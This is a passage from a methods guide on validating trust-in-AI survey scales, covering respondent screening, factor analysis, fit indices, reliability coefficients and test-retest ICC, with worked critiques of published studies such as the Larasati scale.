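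Even so, researchers will not identify every agent from its written answers. Rilla and colleagues compared each agent's average answer with the human average, which is easier than judging a single respondent. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors did little better than chance when an agent played one person throughout a survey. Combining several traces of behaviour worked better than the best detector. Most of the agents in these studies ran on models that are now old, and newer ones presumably leave fewer traces.

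Cost does little to deter people from using AI agents to answer surveys, since the agents Rilla and colleagues tested cost at most $1.81 per survey, and the cheapest cost only the electricity to run them. Recruiting through a panel that verifies identities is safer, as is recruiting part of the sample in person. For a medical scale, recruiting in a clinic's waiting room would also reach the older and less technical people whom online panels lack.

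### Exclusions and records

Researchers should write down their rules for excluding people before they see any answers. Otherwise they can try several rules and keep the one that gives the best statistics. In the worked example, removing the people who ticked the same number for every item would lower alpha from 0.93 to 0.80, so a team that chooses its rules afterwards has a reason to leave them in.

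The team could exclude anyone who leaves the video page in under two minutes, rates the 16 items in under 40 seconds, fails two attention checks or has worked on AI. Failing only one check is a poor reason to exclude someone, because conscientious people have lapses too. If the team expects to exclude 10% of respondents and wants 300 usable responses, it needs to recruit 334 people. It should report how many people each rule excluded and whether the results change when those people are included.

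Some respondents will take the survey again later, to show whether their scores are stable. To match their two sets of answers, the team needs to give each person a code that stays the same across surveys. The team should store the code with the date and time, the product the person saw and the order of the items. It doesn't need names, and it should keep contact details in a separate file. A worker's account number doesn't prove that the same person answered both times, because Litman found people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts on Facebook. Asking for the year of birth both times would catch many of the accounts that had been sold.

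## Testing how many dimensions the items measure

Once the answers are in, researchers check how many different things the items measure. They use factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could have produced the correlations among the items. These are the correlations for four made-up items about a cancer app:

| | Accurate | Few mistakes | Like | Enjoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
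| "Its results are accurate." | 1 | | | |
| "It makes few mistakes." | 0.64 | 1 | | |
| "I like this app." | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | |
| "I enjoy using this app." | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

If a single factor explained the correlations among all four items, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. No set of four loadings reproduces this table. The best fit is a loading of about 0.65 for every item, which predicts a correlation of 0.43 for every pair. That is too low for the pair of accuracy items and the pair of liking items, and too high for the other four pairs.

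Two factors reproduce the table exactly if each item loads 0.8 on its own factor and the factors correlate at 0.5. Items on the same factor then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and items on different factors correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.

Researchers need to know how many dimensions the items measure before they add up any ratings. Suppose one patient rates the accuracy items 6 and the liking items 2, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean of 4, even though only the first believes the app is accurate. The testing *Standards* therefore treat a scale's internal structure as a separate kind of evidence. Rios and Wells explain that the relationships among the items have to match the construct the scores are supposed to represent.

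Factor analysis has two main forms. In exploratory factor analysis (EFA), researchers derive a structure from the correlations between items. In confirmatory factor analysis (CFA), they specify a structure beforehand and test how well it reproduces those correlations.

### Exploring 14 items on generative AI

Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) used both exploratory factor analysis (EFA) and confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) for *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. They began with 14 items in five provisional domains: competence, benevolence, integrity, social-emotional responsiveness and transparency. A pilot survey of 127 people suggested three factors. The team revised the wording after 68 interviews with students and teachers at a high school, but kept all 14 items for the main survey in December 2025. After excluding 293 of 1,227 responses, they used 455 from the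 first wave for the EFA and 479 from the second for the CFA.

An EFA usually starts with two checks of whether the correlations are worth analysing. Bartlett's test shows whether they could all be zero in the population. It is very easy to pass. With 16 items and 300 people, a correlation of 0.09 between every two items is enough. The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure (KMO) is more informative:

KMO = Σr² / (Σr² + Σp²)

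Here r is the correlation between two items, and p is their partial correlation, the correlation left after removing what the two share with the other items. KMO is high if most of the overlap between two items also involves other items. Lai and colleagues got 0.944, and values above 0.9 count as excellent.

Next, the researchers chose the number of factors by parallel analysis. In this method, software creates many sets of random answers with the same numbers of people and items as the real data, then computes eigenvalues for both. An eigenvalue measures how much variance a factor accounts for, in units of one item's variance. Researchers keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one in the random data.

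An older rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. But eigenvalues always average 1, so the rule would keep six or seven factors even from 14 unrelated items. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) cites a finding that most EFAs still use this rule or another outdated one.

Parallel analysis supported three factors for the Chinese items, but it doesn't always point to a single number of factors. For the HAITS items in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, it supported both four and five. The researchers chose four, partly because that solution was easier to interpret.

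The factors then need rotating, because many different sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations. For the four-item table, the software might first return one factor on which every item loads 0.69, and a second on which the accuracy items load 0.40 and the liking items −0.40. These loadings reproduce the correlations as exactly as the loadings of 0.8 do. Rotation converts them into the loadings of 0.8, so that each item loads mainly on one factor and the factors are easier to name. Lai and colleagues used an oblique rotation, which allows factors to correlate. This suits trust, since people who think an AI is competent often think well of it in other ways.

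### Deciding which items to drop

Lai and colleagues had four numerical criteria for a good item. Its main loading should be at least 0.40, its other loadings below 0.30, and the gap between the two largest at least 0.20. The factors should also explain at least 40% of its variance. They dropped four items:

| Item | Largest loading | Second largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence 1 | 0.594 (instrumental) | 0.181 | Dropped |
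| Benevolence 2 | 0.504 (instrumental) | 0.168 | Dropped |
| Benevolence 3 | 0.577 (relational) | 0.297 | Kept |
| Integrity 1 | 0.585 (instrumental) | 0.213 | Dropped |
| Integrity 2 | 0.424 (instrumental) | 0.297 | Dropped |

Of the four dropped items, only Integrity 2 failed a criterion, with a gap of 0.127. Lai and colleagues removed the other three, which met all four criteria, because they loaded on the same factor as the competence items and made that factor harder to interpret. When the team repeated the analysis with the remaining ten items, one competence item had a gap of only 0.174. They kept it because it passed under a second method and covered part of competence.

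These judgements are reasonable, but they mean the move from five domains to three was partly the researchers' choice. The respondents apparently judged honesty and competence together. The team could have kept the integrity items and given the factor a broader name, but it dropped them, so the final scale has no item about whether the AI is truthful.

The three factors are instrumental trust (three items), relational trust (four) and transparency-grounded trust (three). All three transparency items begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if", followed by an improvement such as giving sources. A person who distrusts AI completely can agree with these items, so researchers need to read the items closely even when they form a clean factor.

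The shared opening may even have created the factor. *The Dimensionality of the 19-Item Copenhagen Burnout Inventory Adapted for Students* warns that parallel wording can produce subscales that look like separate constructs. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer conditional items differently. When they analysed the three scores together, higher transparency scores went with less frequent use of AI. Leaving these items out of a total trust score would be safer, because they can make a sceptic look trusting.

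### Confirming the structure with new people

A CFA begins with a model that states which item belongs to which factor. Here, each of the ten items loads on one factor, and the three factors may correlate. The software finds the parameter values that bring the model's predicted variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. Good fit means the two sets are close. *Dynamic Fit Index Cutoffs* (McNeish and Wolf, 2023) points out that good fit doesn't mean the factors explain much of the variation in the answers, so a model with weak loadings can fit very well.

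Ten items have 10 × 11/2 = 55 variances and covariances. The model estimates ten loadings, ten error variances and three correlations between factors, or 23 values. The remaining 32 are its degrees of freedom (df), the number of ways in which the data could have contradicted it. Researchers summarize the result with several figures:

- Chi-square (χ²) grows with the gap between model and data and with the sample size. If the model is exactly right, it should be about as large as df.
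- RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))] expresses the misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for the number of people, N.
- CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀) compares the model with a baseline (subscript 0) in which no items correlate. A value of 1 is best.
- TLI makes a similar comparison using χ²/df, so it penalizes complicated models more.
- SRMR is roughly the typical difference between an observed correlation and the one the model predicts.

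Lai and colleagues compared their model with a single-factor model. They fitted each model twice, once with maximum likelihood (ML), which treats the five answer options as evenly spaced numbers, and once with WLSMV, which treats them only as ordered categories.

| Model and method | χ² (df) | CFI | TLI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors, ML | 108.7 (32) | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
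| One factor, ML | 573.9 (35) | 0.767 | 0.701 | 0.179 | 0.092 |
| Three factors, WLSMV | 134.1 (32) | 0.985 | 0.978 | 0.082 | 0.040 |
| One factor, WLSMV | 819.5 (35) | 0.881 | 0.847 | 0.217 | 0.102 |

Three factors clearly describe the answers better than one. The three-factor model's absolute fit is less impressive, with an RMSEA above the usual limit of 0.06 under both methods.

The CFA needed new people because researchers use an EFA to choose the number of factors and the items that look best in one sample, and some of what looks good there is due to chance. A CFA on the same answers would show the same chance patterns. The HAITS study also used separate samples, with 1,546 people for the EFA and 1,426 for the CFA (CFI 0.956, RMSEA 0.055).

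Testing the structure again on new respondents from the same source only guards against a chance result. Both Chinese waves came from one online panel in the same month, and two-thirds of the respondents had a university degree. The structure could still differ among older or less educated people.

### The Larasati scale's eight dimensions

Larasati and colleagues skipped the EFA because they had set their eight dimensions beforehand. Their first survey gave a KMO of 0.946 and a Bartlett chi-square of 3,634.78 with 120 degrees of freedom, so they concluded that the data were suitable for factor analysis.

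The high KMO also suggests that the dimensions overlap. If eight pairs of items measured eight quite different things, the two items in each pair would share a lot that no other item shared, so their partial correlation would be large and the KMO would be lower. With loadings of 0.85, the KMO would be about 0.63 if all the dimensions correlated at 0.2, and about 0.96, close to the actual figure, if they correlated at 0.75.

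The CFA produced these results:

| Model | χ² | df | CFI | TLI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight correlated factors | 124.209 | 76 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| One factor | about 695 | 104 | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.138 | 0.068 |

Larasati and colleagues don't report the degrees of freedom or the chi-square of the one-factor model, but readers can derive both. Sixteen items have 16 × 17/2 = 136 variances and covariances. The eight-factor model estimates 60 values, which leaves 136 − 60 = 76 degrees of freedom. With 300 respondents,

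RMSEA = √[(124.209 − 76) / (76 × 299)] = 0.046

This matches the published value. Bartlett's test and the CFI both use a baseline of uncorrelated items, and converting the Bartlett result gives a baseline chi-square of about 3,724. The CFI is then 1 − 48.2/3,604, or 0.987, which also agrees with the published figure. The published figures are therefore consistent with the model the paper describes.

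The one-factor model fits badly. Larasati and colleagues fitted it only to check whether alpha was a suitable measure of reliability, but it is also the only rival model they report.

### Fixed and tailored cutoffs

Larasati and colleagues judged the fit by widely used cutoffs: CFI and TLI above 0.95, RMSEA below 0.06 and SRMR below 0.08. The eight-factor model meets all four. These cutoffs come from simulations that Hu and Bentler published in 1999, in which three factors had five items each.

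Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023), in *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, simulated about six million datasets to test how well fixed cutoffs carry over to other models. They set each cutoff so that it would wrongly reject a correct model 5% of the time. For one factor with six items and 200 respondents, the right CFI cutoff was 0.813 when the loadings were 0.4, and 0.979 when they were 0.8. The usual 0.95 would reject many correct models with weak items and accept too many incorrect models with strong items, which most of the Larasati items are.

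The alternative is to tailor the cutoffs to the model. Goretzko and colleagues describe how McNeish and Wolf do it:

1. The researcher enters the model, its loadings and the sample size.
2. The software simulates many datasets in which the model is correct, fits the model to each and records the fit indices.
3. It simulates more datasets from a version with an extra path, such as an item that also belongs to a second factor. It fits the original model, which is now wrong, and records the indices again.
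4. It looks for a cutoff that accepts the correct model and rejects the wrong one, each about 95% of the time. If the two sets of results overlap too much, no such cutoff exists.

Goretzko and colleagues applied this method to 34 published models. The average cutoffs were 0.973 for CFI, 0.053 for RMSEA and 0.050 for SRMR, and only 14% of the models passed on CFI. The Larasati figures would meet these averages, but the scale needs its own cutoffs. Larasati and colleagues don't publish the eight-factor loadings, so readers can only approximate the simulation.

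A stricter kind of tailored cutoff uses only datasets in which the model is correct, and here it can be calculated without simulation. If the eight-factor model were exactly right and the answers normally distributed, chi-square would be below 97.4 in 95% of samples. With 300 people, this corresponds to an RMSEA below 0.031 and a CFI above 0.994. The Larasati scale meets neither cutoff. Equivalently, its chi-square of 124.2 is above 97.4, with a p value of about 0.0004 that the paper doesn't mention.

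Methodologists disagree about how much this matters. *Rethinking Structural Equation Modeling in Political Science* (2025) argues that the chi-square test should remain the main measure of fit because the other indices derive from it. Goretzko and colleagues reply, in effect, that no model of real answers is exactly right, so with a large enough sample, the test will reject every model, even over trivial errors.

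The Larasati scale's SRMR of 0.023 means that the errors are small on average, and ratings on a seven-point scale are never exactly normally distributed, which can inflate chi-square. But a sample of 300 is not large enough to justify ignoring a significant result. A few pairs of items might account for most of the misfit. Groskurth and colleagues recommend inspecting such local errors and testing alternative models, in addition to tailoring the cutoffs. The Larasati paper could have listed the largest differences between observed and predicted correlations in a few lines.

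Correlated factors can also hide a model's errors. In one of Groskurth and colleagues' simulations, two factors had a true correlation of 0.30 and some items belonged to both, but the fitted model assigned each item to only one. When a third of the items belonged to both factors, the estimated correlation rose to 0.54, and the fit indices were better than when fewer items did. The same could happen with the Larasati scale. Its second institutional credibility item expresses confidence in the system's "capability", which is close to technical competence. If the item belongs to both dimensions, a model that assigns it to only one can still appear to fit well by overestimating the correlation between them.

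### Rival models that might fit as well

The eight-factor model also had an easy test because each factor has only two items. Of the 120 correlations among the 16 items, eight are between items in the same pair, and the model can match those almost automatically by adjusting the loadings. Its fit therefore mainly depends on whether the two items in each pair relate to the other 14 items in the same proportions.

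Near-duplicates such as the two helpfulness items pass this test easily, because whatever correlates with one will correlate about as strongly with the other. Two similar items about the app's colours would probably pass too, and would then look like a ninth dimension of trust. A good fit would be more convincing with three or four different items per dimension, because the model could fail in more ways.

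Reliability, technical competence and helpfulness are all about whether the system works, so a model that merges them into one factor might describe the answers nearly as well. It would have six factors and 89 degrees of freedom. The paper doesn't report whether this model fits noticeably worse.

*The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) shows why it is worth comparing models with different numbers of factors. It used an eleven-item scale of trust in AI and tested a two-factor model against a three-factor one. The two fit almost equally well, with a CFI of 0.955 for two factors and 0.957 for three. But in the three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, meaning that people who rated the AI highly on one almost always rated it highly on the other. The researchers chose the two-factor model.

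### A general factor above the eight

The Larasati scale might also measure one general attitude together with several narrower ones. A model with eight correlated factors allows for this but doesn't show it. Researchers commonly represent a general factor in one of two ways.

In a second-order model, the general factor influences the eight dimensions, which in turn influence the items. General trust would make a person think the app is more reliable, which would raise her ratings on the two reliability items. The model replaces the 28 free correlations between dimensions with eight loadings on the general factor, so it has 96 degrees of freedom.

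In a bifactor model, the general factor influences every item directly. Each pair of items also has its own factor, which covers only what the pair shares beyond the general attitude. The reliability items, for example, might also share a belief about consistency, or merely similar wording.

With three or more items per dimension, the second-order and bifactor models usually make different predictions. *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of the LA-Mental Health Scale* compared them for a scale with four dimensions. The second-order model had a CFI of 0.923, the same as the correlated model, and the bifactor model had 0.951. But the bifactor model had about 25 more parameters to estimate, and adding parameters tends to improve fit whether or not the theory is right.

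A model can also fit better on one index and worse on another. *Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale* kept a model with correlated factors over a bifactor model, which had a better CFI (0.977 compared with 0.943) but a worse RMSEA (0.084 compared with 0.065).

Answers to the Larasati scale's 16 items can't show whether the bifactor or the second-order model is right, because both models predict the same correlations. In the bifactor model, each pair of items has its own factor. Two items can't determine two separate loadings on that factor, so researchers have to set them equal. The model then estimates 16 general loadings, eight pair loadings and 16 error variances, which leaves 96 degrees of freedom, as in the second-order model.

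Researchers could still check whether either version fits about as well as eight freely correlated factors. Each version has 20 more degrees of freedom than the eight-factor model, which has a chi-square of 124, so a version with a chi-square above about 156 would fit significantly worse. Larasati and colleagues did not fit either version.

The poor fit of the one-factor model doesn't rule out a strong general factor. Suppose a general attitude makes all items correlate at 0.54, and similar wording raises the correlation within each pair of items to 0.72. A one-factor model would then have an RMSEA of about 0.11 from the similar wording alone. The published RMSEA is 0.138, so the items probably also form groups beyond these pairs.

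### How the structure changes the scoring

The strength of the general factor determines which scores are worth reporting. Researchers often measure it with omega hierarchical, the share of the variance in total scores that comes from the general factor. Another measure is explained common variance, the general factor's share of the variance that all the factors explain together. As a rough guide, *Italian Adaptation and Psychometric Validation of the Cardiac Distress Inventory* treats an omega hierarchical of at least 0.80 and an explained common variance of at least 0.70 as support for a single total score.

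| Finding | Suitable scores |
|---|---|
| The general factor is weak | Eight separate scores and no total |
| The general factor is strong and the dimensions add little | One total |
| The general factor is fairly strong and the dimensions add reliable information | A total and separate scores |

*Development and Validation of a Multidimensional Population-Based Healthy Aging Scale* is an example of the last case. It found an omega hierarchical of 0.692 and concluded that both the total score and the subdomain scores should be reported.

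Larasati and colleagues report neither measure, but we can estimate both from their other results. If every item loads 0.85 on its dimension and all the dimensions correlate at 0.75, which are both close to the published averages, each item's loading on the general factor is 0.85 × √0.75 = 0.736. The average loading in the published one-factor model is 0.737, so these assumptions seem realistic.

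If each item has a variance of 1, the sum of the 16 items has a variance of about 149. The general factor contributes (16 × 0.736)², or about 139, of that. Omega hierarchical is therefore 139/149 = 0.93, and explained common variance is 0.75. A single total score would be defensible by the rough guide above.

The eight separate scores are worse measures of what they are meant to capture. Under the same assumptions, about 63% of the variance in a two-item score comes from the general factor, 21% from the dimension itself and 16% from error. A low helpfulness score would mostly mean that the person thinks poorly of the app in general.

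Designers who want to know what to improve should therefore look at how far a person's score on each dimension is above or below their total score. But error makes up 16 of the remaining 37 percentage points, so this comparison is more useful for averages over many users than for one person. It is probably more useful for understandability than for the other dimensions, because understandability is less closely related to them.

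A strong general factor may also reflect something other than trust. A habit of agreeing with the 16 positive items would produce one, as would differences between the apps whose ratings Larasati and colleagues pooled.

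## Testing reliability

A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

At a reliability of 0.80, true scores account for 80% of the variance in observed scores and random error for the other 20%. Nobody can observe true scores, so researchers estimate reliability by comparing measurements that should agree. They can compare people's answers to different items on one occasion to assess internal consistency, or the same people's scores on two occasions to assess test-retest reliability.

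Each comparison misses errors that the other can detect. If a news story about AI raises all of a woman's ratings for a day, her ratings still agree with one another, and only a retest would reveal the error. If she misreads one item the same way both times, the retest won't reveal the error, but her answer to that item may be inconsistent with her other answers.

Researchers sometimes treat internal consistency as evidence that scores are stable over time. De Duro and colleagues found alphas of 0.893 and 0.781 for the two dimensions of TILLMI and took high internal consistency as a sign of "stable and coherent measurements". The alphas do suggest that the measurements are coherent, but they come from a single round of answers, so they can't show whether anyone's score would be the same a week later.

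### Alpha and omega

The full formula for alpha, also called Cronbach's alpha, is:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σsᵢ² / s²)

Here k is the number of items, sᵢ² is the variance of item i and s² is the variance of the total score. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the total is just the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people give the same answer to every item, alpha is 1. When all items have the same variance, the formula depends only on the number of items and their average correlation r:

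α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha equals the reliability only if all the items measure one factor equally strongly and their errors are independent. If some items are weaker than others, alpha is too low. If the errors are positively correlated, for example because two items share an odd phrase, alpha can be too high.

Omega drops the requirement of equal strength by using the loadings from a factor analysis:

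ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σθ]

λ is an item's loading and θ is its error variance. Suppose four items load 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 on one factor. The loadings add up to 2.4 and the error variances to 2.2, so omega is 5.76/7.96, or 0.72. The average correlation among these items is 0.33, which gives an alpha of only 0.66. Omega still assumes that the factor model is right and that the errors are independent, so it doesn't solve the problem of the odd phrase.

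Larasati and colleagues report an alpha of 0.948 for their full 16-item scale, and values between 0.950 and 0.951 for three versions of omega. Alpha and omega are close because the items have fairly similar loadings, from 0.567 to 0.838.

The published loadings of the one-factor model add up to 11.80 and the error variances to 7.21, so the overall omega is 11.80²/(11.80² + 7.21), or 0.951. This matches the published omega, which suggests that the published figure comes from the one-factor model, even though that model fits the answers badly. An omega based on the eight-factor model would be about 0.97, because it would also count variance shared only by the two items in a pair as signal.

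Larasati and colleagues took the agreement between the three omegas as a sign that their model fits well. But the three versions differ only in how they calculate the variance of the total score. A model can match that variance while overestimating some correlations and underestimating others, as the one-factor model evidently does.

### Why a high alpha does not show a single dimension

A scale could have eight items about trust in AI and eight about enjoying gardening. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.6 and items on different topics don't correlate at all, the average correlation is 0.28, because 56 of the 120 pairs of items are on the same topic. Alpha for all 16 items is then 0.86, which most researchers would consider good, although the total score adds up two unrelated things.

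Alpha is high here because the scale is long. A published alpha of 0.948 for 16 items requires an average correlation between items of only 0.53. The same effect appears in the 12-item Jian scale. When McGrath and colleagues left out its second item, the other 11 had average correlations of 0.52 to 0.62 across several AI applications, and alphas of 0.92 to 0.95. Two items correlated at 0.52 would have an alpha of 0.68.

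Kopka and colleagues report an alpha of 0.95 for all ten TAIGHA items together, although their model has separate factors for trust and distrust. The two factors are strongly related, but the alpha is not evidence for either a one-factor or a two-factor model.

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* describes an alpha of 0.70 as commonly accepted and 0.80 to 0.95 as preferable, but elsewhere sets a minimum of 0.90. The 0.90 minimum makes sense when a score will influence a decision about one person, but 0.70 can be enough for comparing the averages of large groups.

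### What two items can show

With two items, the formula for alpha becomes 2r/(1 + r). Readers can turn it around to recover the correlation between the items:

r = α / (2 − α)

For the reliability dimension (the app's consistency, not the scale's), this gives 0.723/1.277, or 0.57. The last column below shows the alpha that the Spearman-Brown formula, 2α/(1 + α), predicts for each dimension with four items of the same quality instead of two.

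| Dimension | Published alpha | Correlation between the two items | Expected alpha with four items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.723 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Understandability | 0.786 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Faith | 0.829 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| User autonomy | 0.829 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Technical competence | 0.837 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Personal attachment | 0.839 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.868 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
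| Institutional credibility | 0.914 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

All eight alphas pass the 0.70 threshold that Larasati and colleagues used. The reliability dimension would gain the most from extra items, and institutional credibility would gain very little. Two more reliability items would raise that dimension's alpha from 0.72 to 0.84.

Both institutional credibility items mention a reputable institution and some form of regulation or consumer protection, so people are partly answering the same question twice. Because of this overlap, having the highest alpha doesn't make them the best pair. The two helpfulness items, which are nearly identical, have the second-highest alpha. The two reliability items have more distinct content, since one is about producing the expected results and the other is about responding the same way at different times.

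Similar wording can raise alpha while making the score a worse measure of the attitude, because alpha rises with any variance the items share, including variance from respondents misreading both items in the same way. Suppose two differently worded items each have a variance of 1, of which 0.57 comes from the attitude and 0.43 from independent error. They correlate at 0.57, alpha is 0.73, and the attitude accounts for 73% of the variance in their total. If the second item is instead a paraphrase of the first, the attitude might still contribute 0.57 to each item, but with 0.27 now coming from the shared phrasing and only 0.16 from independent error. The correlation then rises to 0.84 and alpha to 0.91, but the attitude's share of the variance in the total falls to 62%.

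A high alpha doesn't prove that the items are repetitive, though. The two trust items in the short version of TAIGHA have an alpha of 0.88, which implies a correlation of 0.79, yet they ask about quite different things. One asks whether the person feels positive about relying on the advice, and the other whether they believe it will help them make good decisions. Kopka and colleagues chose these items partly because they correlated strongly with the other trust items in the same set of responses, so the alpha may be somewhat inflated. Researchers have to read the items to know whether a high alpha comes from repetition.

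Alpha also depends on who answers. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence* used an eight-item scale of trust in AI whose alpha was originally 0.869 but was 0.944 in the paper's survey of nurses. If random error was the same both times, the nurses' scores must have had a standard deviation about 1.5 times as large. More varied opinions and careless respondents who tick the same number throughout can both make the same items look more reliable. Researchers therefore need to report alpha for their own respondents and not just cite the figure from the original paper.

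### Asking the same people again

In a retest, the same people rate the same system with the same items on two occasions. Changing the system or the items makes the result harder to interpret, because a person who rates two different apps differently may be accurately reporting their trust in each.

The interval between the two tests has to be long enough for people to forget their answers but short enough for their trust not to change. After half an hour, many respondents will remember roughly how they answered 16 questions, and those who want to seem consistent will repeat their answers, which makes the scale look more stable than it is. After six months, respondents may have used several new AI products, so a low correlation could mean either that the scale is unreliable or that their trust has changed.

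Trust can change much faster than that when people gain experience with the system. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) used a 19-item scale to measure the trust of 45 people before and after an experiment with an AI driving assistant. The average score rose from 50.70 to 59.97, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.61. That correlation would be low for a retest, but this experiment wasn't one, because the participants learned something about the assistant in between.

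*Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) provides a good example of a retest, although the 13-item scale it developed measures how carefully people check and reflect on what AI tells them rather than how much they trust it. 92 students in Singapore answered twice, one week apart, and 122 people answered twice, two weeks apart. The agreement between the two scores, on a measure explained below, was 0.70 after one week (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79) and 0.65 after two (0.53 to 0.74). Because the confidence intervals overlap a great deal and the second group was about three years older on average, it is unclear whether the longer gap made any difference.

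The same scale had an alpha of 0.88 in an earlier sample of 376 Americans. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but alpha is often higher than test-retest reliability because it doesn't account for day-to-day changes in people's answers.

For a cancer app, a week or two between the two tests seems reasonable. Larasati and colleagues recommend one to seven days for future work. Showing the video again before the retest is probably better, because the scale is meant to capture a reaction to a system the person has just seen. A second viewing could change some opinions, but without it people would be rating a fading memory. The team can also shuffle the items to make the first answers harder to recall, and ask whether the person has used or read about medical AI since the first test.

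### The intraclass correlation

Pearson's r, the ordinary correlation, shows whether people keep their position relative to one another between the test and the retest. It does not detect a shift that is the same for everyone. If each person scores exactly one point higher at the retest, r is still 1.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) can count such a shift as disagreement. It divides the variance between people by a total variance, and its variants differ in what that total includes. Let P be the variance between people, O the variance that comes from a change in the average between occasions, and E the remaining error:

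- Absolute agreement, ICC(2,1) = P / (P + O + E)
- Consistency, ICC(3,1) = P / (P + E)

If everyone's score rises by exactly one point between two tests, and the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 1.3, the variance between people (P) is 1.69, the variance between occasions (O) is 0.5 and the error variance (E) is 0. Consistency, P/(P + E), is then 1, but absolute agreement, P/(P + O + E), is only 1.69/2.19, or 0.77.

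The driving experiment's published averages, standard deviations and correlation are enough to calculate both variants of the ICC. Pearson's r is 0.61, the ICC for consistency is 0.60 and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.49. The choice of variant matters much less when the average hardly changes between tests. *Development of the nursing artificial intelligence readiness scale for nursing students* retested 45 people after two weeks, and their average fell from 72.27 to 71.78. Pearson's r was 0.956 and the ICC was 0.952.

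A simpler one-way version, ICC(1,1), doesn't separate the change in the average from other error. It suits data in which the measurements have no common order, so it is rarely the best choice for a retest with a clear first and second occasion.

The second number in ICC(2,1) is how many measurements go into the score. ICC(2,1) is the reliability of a score from one occasion, and ICC(2,2) is the reliability of a person's average score over two occasions. The average is more reliable because some of the error cancels out. If a single score has an ICC of 0.74, the average of two has an ICC of about 0.85. Most researchers will give a trust scale once, so they need ICC(2,1).

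The critical thinking study also shows how to plan the number of respondents. It aimed for a confidence interval 0.15 wide and assumed an ICC of 0.80, which required about 90 people. The actual ICC after one week was 0.70, and the interval was 0.21 wide. Reaching the intended precision at an ICC of 0.70 would have required about 180 people.

### The margin of error for one person

Larasati and colleagues report an ICC of 0.7377 for their scale. In the guidelines that *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* follows, values from 0.50 to 0.75 are moderate, those from 0.75 to 0.90 are good and higher ones are excellent. A coefficient of 0.74 may sound respectable, but its meaning is clearer in points on the scale. The standard error of measurement makes the conversion:

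SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The paper gives no standard deviation for the total score. If it is 1.3 on the scale from 1 to 7, the standard error of measurement is 1.3 × √0.26, or 0.66, and the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.66, or about 1.3 points either way. For a patient who scores 5.0, the plausible range is therefore 3.7 to 6.3, from slightly below the middle of the scale to strong trust.

The margin is the standard deviation multiplied by 1.96 × √(1 − reliability). At a reliability of 0.74, that multiplier is almost exactly 1, so the margin is always about one standard deviation.

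Using the alpha of 0.948 instead of the ICC would shrink the margin to about 0.6 points. That margin only covers inconsistency between the items on one occasion, so it is too small for predicting how the patient would score next week.

Changes in one person's score are even harder to interpret, because both scores contain error. The SEM of the difference is 0.66 × √2, or 0.94, so error could plausibly account for a change of up to 1.8 points in a patient's score. If a developer adds an explanation to the app and one patient's score rises from 4.5 to 5.5, that alone is weak evidence that the explanation worked.

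Measurement error mostly averages out across a group. If 100 patients rate both versions, it contributes only about ±0.2 points to the average change. A scale with a reliability of 0.74 can therefore be good enough to compare two designs but too imprecise to identify a patient who trusts an app too much.

### The second Larasati survey

The ICC comes from a second survey on Mechanical Turk, which was open for a month and had 304 respondents. They rated prototypes of healthcare AI instead of the videos from the first survey. Larasati and colleagues don't report which variant of the ICC they used or its confidence interval. If all 304 people gave two scores each, the interval would be about 0.68 to 0.79. If the reported ICC is for the average of scores from two occasions, the ICC for a single score would be only 0.58.

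A bigger problem is that Larasati and colleagues give conflicting accounts of who answered twice. They write in the results that the ICC compares ratings from "the same participants" 30 minutes to one hour apart, but in the discussion they write that they repeated the survey with "a different group of participants".

The numbers fit poorly with the possibility that the same people took both surveys. The second survey had four more respondents than the first, and about 66 people in the first were between 40 and 50, compared with 48 in the second. An interval of an hour at most would also be strange for two surveys that were open for two weeks and a month. If the same people did return, they rated a filmed product the first time and a prototype the second, so any real difference in their trust would count as error. An ICC of 0.74 would then show that people who trust one medical AI tend to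 trust another, but not how precisely the scale measures trust in either.

A more likely explanation is that the second survey had new respondents who each answered twice within the hour, which would make both statements in the paper true. If they rated the same prototype both times, 0.74 does estimate test-retest reliability, but over a very short interval. Remembering their first answers would probably have raised the figure, so it could well be lower after a week. If they used a different prototype before each rating, the ICC again mixes error with real differences between the systems.

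Another possibility is that the new respondents answered only once each. In that case, nobody has a pair of scores, so the data cannot show whether each person's score is stable. Matching each person with a stranger from the first survey would give an ICC near zero, so the 0.74 would have to come from some other comparison, such as the average rating of each item in the two surveys. That could show that the same items tend to get high ratings in both samples, which is useful, but it would not show whether one person's score is repeatable.

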